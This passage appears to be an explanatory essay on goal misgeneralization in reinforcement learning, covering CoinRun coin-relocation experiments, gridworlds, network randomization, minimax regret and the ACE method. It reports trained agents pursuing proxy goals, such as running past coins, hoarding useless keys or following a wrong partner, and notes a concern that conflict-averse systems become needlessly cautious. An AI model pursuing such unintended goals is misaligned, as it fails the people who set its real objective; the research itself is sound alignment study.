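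The researchers tested this definition in a small grid world. It gave the goal-directed explanation a probability of 0.9999 for paths to either a moved goal or the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wandered after an unfamiliar start. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the evidence from CoinRun comes from observing the agent's behavior.

### Coins taken in passing

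*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent took the coin in 59.13% of them. This doesn't by itself show that it was seeking the coin, because a moved coin often lies on the route to the end, and an agent that ignores it will still run into it fairly often.

For comparison, a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right took the coin 55.50% of the time. Over 50,000 levels, chance would rarely shift a score by more than half a percentage point, so the trained agent really did better. But it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it probably survived to pass more coins. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

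A stricter baseline keeps the trained agent but makes the coin invisible. The agent is just as skilled but can take coins only by accident. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the moved coins. Langosco and colleagues got a slightly different result. Even when every training coin had been at the end, their agent ran past visible coins less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicted, so it may have learned a weak response to coins. The two groups used different training algorithms, which may explain the difference.

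The 59.13% is not directly comparable with the earlier results. Koch and colleagues count a goal failure only when the agent misses the coin and reaches the end, and they count deaths and getting stuck separately, whereas Armstrong and colleagues count coins. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the earlier one, and that one of the earlier study's authors confirmed that it used a different baseline.

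### How many coins have to move

Koch and colleagues then trained several agents, placing the coin at random in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. They tested each agent on levels where the coin was always placed at random. Agents trained on more levels with randomly placed coins ran past the coin less often in the test. The paper gives the failure rates only as a graph, but Langosco and colleagues point out that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's performance.

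Jack Koch and Langosco also described the project in a post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021). A reader, adamShimi, estimated from its graph that moving the coin in 2% of training levels cut the failures to about a third. He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the coin moved in more levels. He suggested that these agents had perhaps learned that running right was not enough but were not yet competent at anything more complicated.

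An effect this large is surprising, because an agent loses little reward by ignoring the moved coins. In Armstrong and colleagues' replication, an agent that ignored coins failed to take about 41% of the moved ones. At that rate, moving 2% of the coins lowers the agent's average reward by at most 0.8%. Two things probably contribute to the effect. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000 exceptions, which are harder to memorise than to handle with one general rule. The agent also takes more than half of the moved coins by accident, so it often earns the full reward in places where only the coin could explain it.

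Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels. In one run, they placed the training coins at three possible positions in the rightmost 20% of the level, spaced 10% of the level's length apart. In testing, this agent took coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one. Their video page, *coinrun videos*, shows it alongside the agent trained with the coin at the end. That second agent dodges the monsters, reaches the end and runs out of time with no reward.

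Agents needed far more varied training in a maze than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, and enlarged the region step by step. The agent got better at mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it relied on location until the region was quite large.

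The difference may be that the correlate remains more useful in the maze than in CoinRun. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end and stays there gets no reward for a coin it has missed. In the maze, the cheese is never far from the corner, so the corner remains a good place to start looking. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't tell us how much variation another task needs.

### What the agent was heading for

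An agent that runs right could be heading for the end wall or simply moving right. Koch and colleagues' agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and so guides the actor's training. The researchers recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

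In a further test, the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Correcting the feedback may therefore not correct the behavior, because even if the critic learns to value the right thing, the actor may not learn to pursue it.

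Heat maps would have been misleading here, as they were for X-rays. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton and colleagues, 2020) analysed an ordinary CoinRun agent, and its heat maps suggested that the coin raised the critic's estimate. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved, the coin generally no longer had this effect. Hilton replied that the agent had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the new levels differed in more than the coin's position. The wall experiment avoids this uncertainty because it changes the environment and records what the agent does.

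### From rewards to penalties

Suppose some floor tiles burn an agent, and these tiles are always red. Varying colour independently of heat would add the missing cases, which are cool red tiles and hot tiles of other colours, just as moving the coin added the missing cases in CoinRun. But the agent has to step on these tiles to learn from them, and once it has learned to avoid red tiles, it stops stepping on the cool red ones too.

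In reinforcement learning, an agent normally gets feedback only on what it does, so randomisation would correct missed dangers faster than needless caution. Suppose an agent has learned to avoid red tiles, and its developers then make some red tiles cool and some grey tiles hot. The agent keeps walking on grey tiles, so it soon learns that some of them burn, but it rarely steps on a red tile and finds it cool. If it needs 20 steps on cool red tiles to change its habit but steps on only one red tile in a hundred, it has to come across 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 cool red tiles. If its avoidance grows stronger in the meantime, it may never change.

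This problem rarely arises in CoinRun, because even an agent that ignores coins keeps running into them. Fixed datasets don't have it either. For example, the people who rewrote film reviews supplied the exceptions regardless of what the model had learned. For an agent that does have the problem, developers could start some episodes on cool red tiles, so that it experiences them without choosing them.

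Monster Gridworld, one of Shah and colleagues' environments, comes close to testing randomisation with a penalty. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster hits a shielded agent, the monster and the shield disappear, so shields are worth collecting only while monsters remain.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so training on 25-step episodes did little to distinguish "collect shields while there are monsters" from "always collect shields". In 200-step tests, an agent trained this way often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200 steps, and once the monsters had gone, it picked up shields about as often as an agent acting at random.

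The longer episodes added a missing case, a world without monsters. Avoiding the penalty exposes the agent's mistake here, provided that training lasts long enough, whereas with the red tiles avoiding the penalty hides the mistake. However, the researchers did not vary anything that merely accompanied the collisions, such as the monsters' colour, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether randomisation attaches a penalty to its cause.

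Another example from Shah and colleagues has a clearer correlate of a negative reward. An agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that it doesn't know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, so following the bot was a reliable way to avoid the penalty. When the agent was then paired with a bot that took a wrong order, it kept following the bot despite repeated penalties. It did far worse than random behaviour, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received.

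The agent's developers have suggested training it with a wider range of partners, which would randomise this correlate. Shah and colleagues repeat the suggestion but give no results for it.

Corrective feedback can also come late. In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. As the agent became more skilled, it usually chopped down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the minimum regrowth rate was set to zero, the agent still drove the trees extinct, and they could not grow back.

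### Randomising how things look

To move the coin, someone had to suspect that its position mattered. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, vary many visual features at once without listing them. They pass each image through a layer of random weights before the agent receives it and draw new weights at every training iteration. This changes colours and textures while largely preserving the layout of the scene. With a probability of 10%, they leave out the random layer. An additional loss,

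β · ‖h(f(s)) − h(s)‖²,

penalises differences between the agent's internal representation h of the changed image f(s) and that of the original s, much as ActDiff did for X-rays with shuffled backgrounds.

The table gives percentages from two tests. In the first, agents were trained on one CoinRun level and then played it with new backgrounds. In the second, an image classifier was trained on bright dogs and dark cats and then tested on dark dogs and bright cats.

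| Change to training images | CoinRun, coins taken | Dogs and cats, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 40.3 |
| Random patches covered | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| Brightness and colours varied slightly | 43.1 | 43.5 |
| Colours inverted | 37.5 | 47.1 |
| Colours turned to grey | 26.9 | 70.9 |
| Random layer | 78.1 | 84.4 |

The random layer did best on both. The gain on dogs and cats is good evidence of redirection, because the test reversed the link with brightness and nothing in the method favoured the reversed link. A method that used the knowledge that brightness was the correlate, and started from a pretrained network, reached 90.3%.

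None of this would have taught an agent to go to the coin when it was moved, because the coin was at the right end of every CoinRun level Lee and colleagues used. An agent could learn to recognise the game in any colours and still run past a coin in the middle of a level.

The method can do without a list of correlates only because it assumes that colour and texture don't affect the correct behaviour, but sometimes they do. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Varying the colours in training might have helped if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines, but it would have removed the causal feature if they wanted it to seek yellow objects.

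### Choosing levels by regret

Rare exceptions have little influence on an average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) turns to a different training objective. The regret of an agent π in a level ℓ is the gap between the best possible result there and its own:

regret(π, ℓ) = max V(π′, ℓ) − V(π, ℓ),

where V is the expected reward and the maximum runs over all possible agents π′. Ordinary training maximises the average of V over the training levels. Minimax regret instead looks for the agent whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. In practice, a second process searches for levels with high regret and the agent trains on those.

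Suppose the coin is worth 10 points, developers have moved it in a fraction p of levels, and an agent misses 41% of the moved coins. The agent loses an average of 4.1 · p points per level by missing them, which is 0.08 points at p = 2% and 0.0004 at p = 0.01%. But in a level where the agent runs past a coin it could have taken, its regret is 10 points, however rare such levels are. A process that selects levels by regret would keep presenting them until the agent took the coin.

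This makes rare cases count only if the level generator can produce them. If the generator always puts the coin at the right end, an agent that runs to the right has no regret in any level, so the search finds nothing to correct.

Regret is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the best possible result in a complicated level. One way to estimate it is to train a second agent and compare the two agents' rewards. If the second agent takes a short cut across cool red tiles and the first walks around them, the difference in reward shows that the first agent's caution was needless. But if both have learned to avoid red, the estimated regret is zero and the mistake goes unnoticed.

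### Features that never changed in training

The correlate can be less visible than a colour or a position. In the game Keys and Chests, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. To prevent this, someone would have had to think of varying the ratio during training.

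Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had built by 2021. They prompted it with ten example dialogues in which the model requests the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none it output questions such as "What's 6?". Including an example without unknowns would have been like moving the coin, although these examples were in the prompt rather than the training data.

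Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with diverse training data is that any training environment has countless features that never change, and developers can't anticipate all the ones that will change later. They imagine an assistant that learns to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and then keeps booking restaurants even though the user now prefers video calls.

Another approach is to keep several rules that fit the training data and ask a person when they conflict. Shah and colleagues warn that a system that acts only when none of the rules conflict may be too cautious. Armstrong and colleagues tested a version of this approach on CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins but received no rewards there, and ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right end of the level. A person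 compared two images, one that scored highly under each function, and picked the coin. After 100,000 more training steps on the chosen function, the agent collected 71.70% of moved coins, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. It collected 65.42% when nobody chose and it pursued the average of the two functions.

The agent also turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had kept jumping against the wall, which is direct evidence that its goal had changed. But unlike the standard agent, it had practised on levels with moved coins. Giving the standard agent the same practice, with a reward for reaching the right end, would show how much of the gain came from practice. ACE is proprietary, and several of the researchers have ties to the company that owns it, so outsiders can't easily check the result. ACE removes the need to list the correlate beforehand, but it still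 needs levels that separate the coin from the right end.
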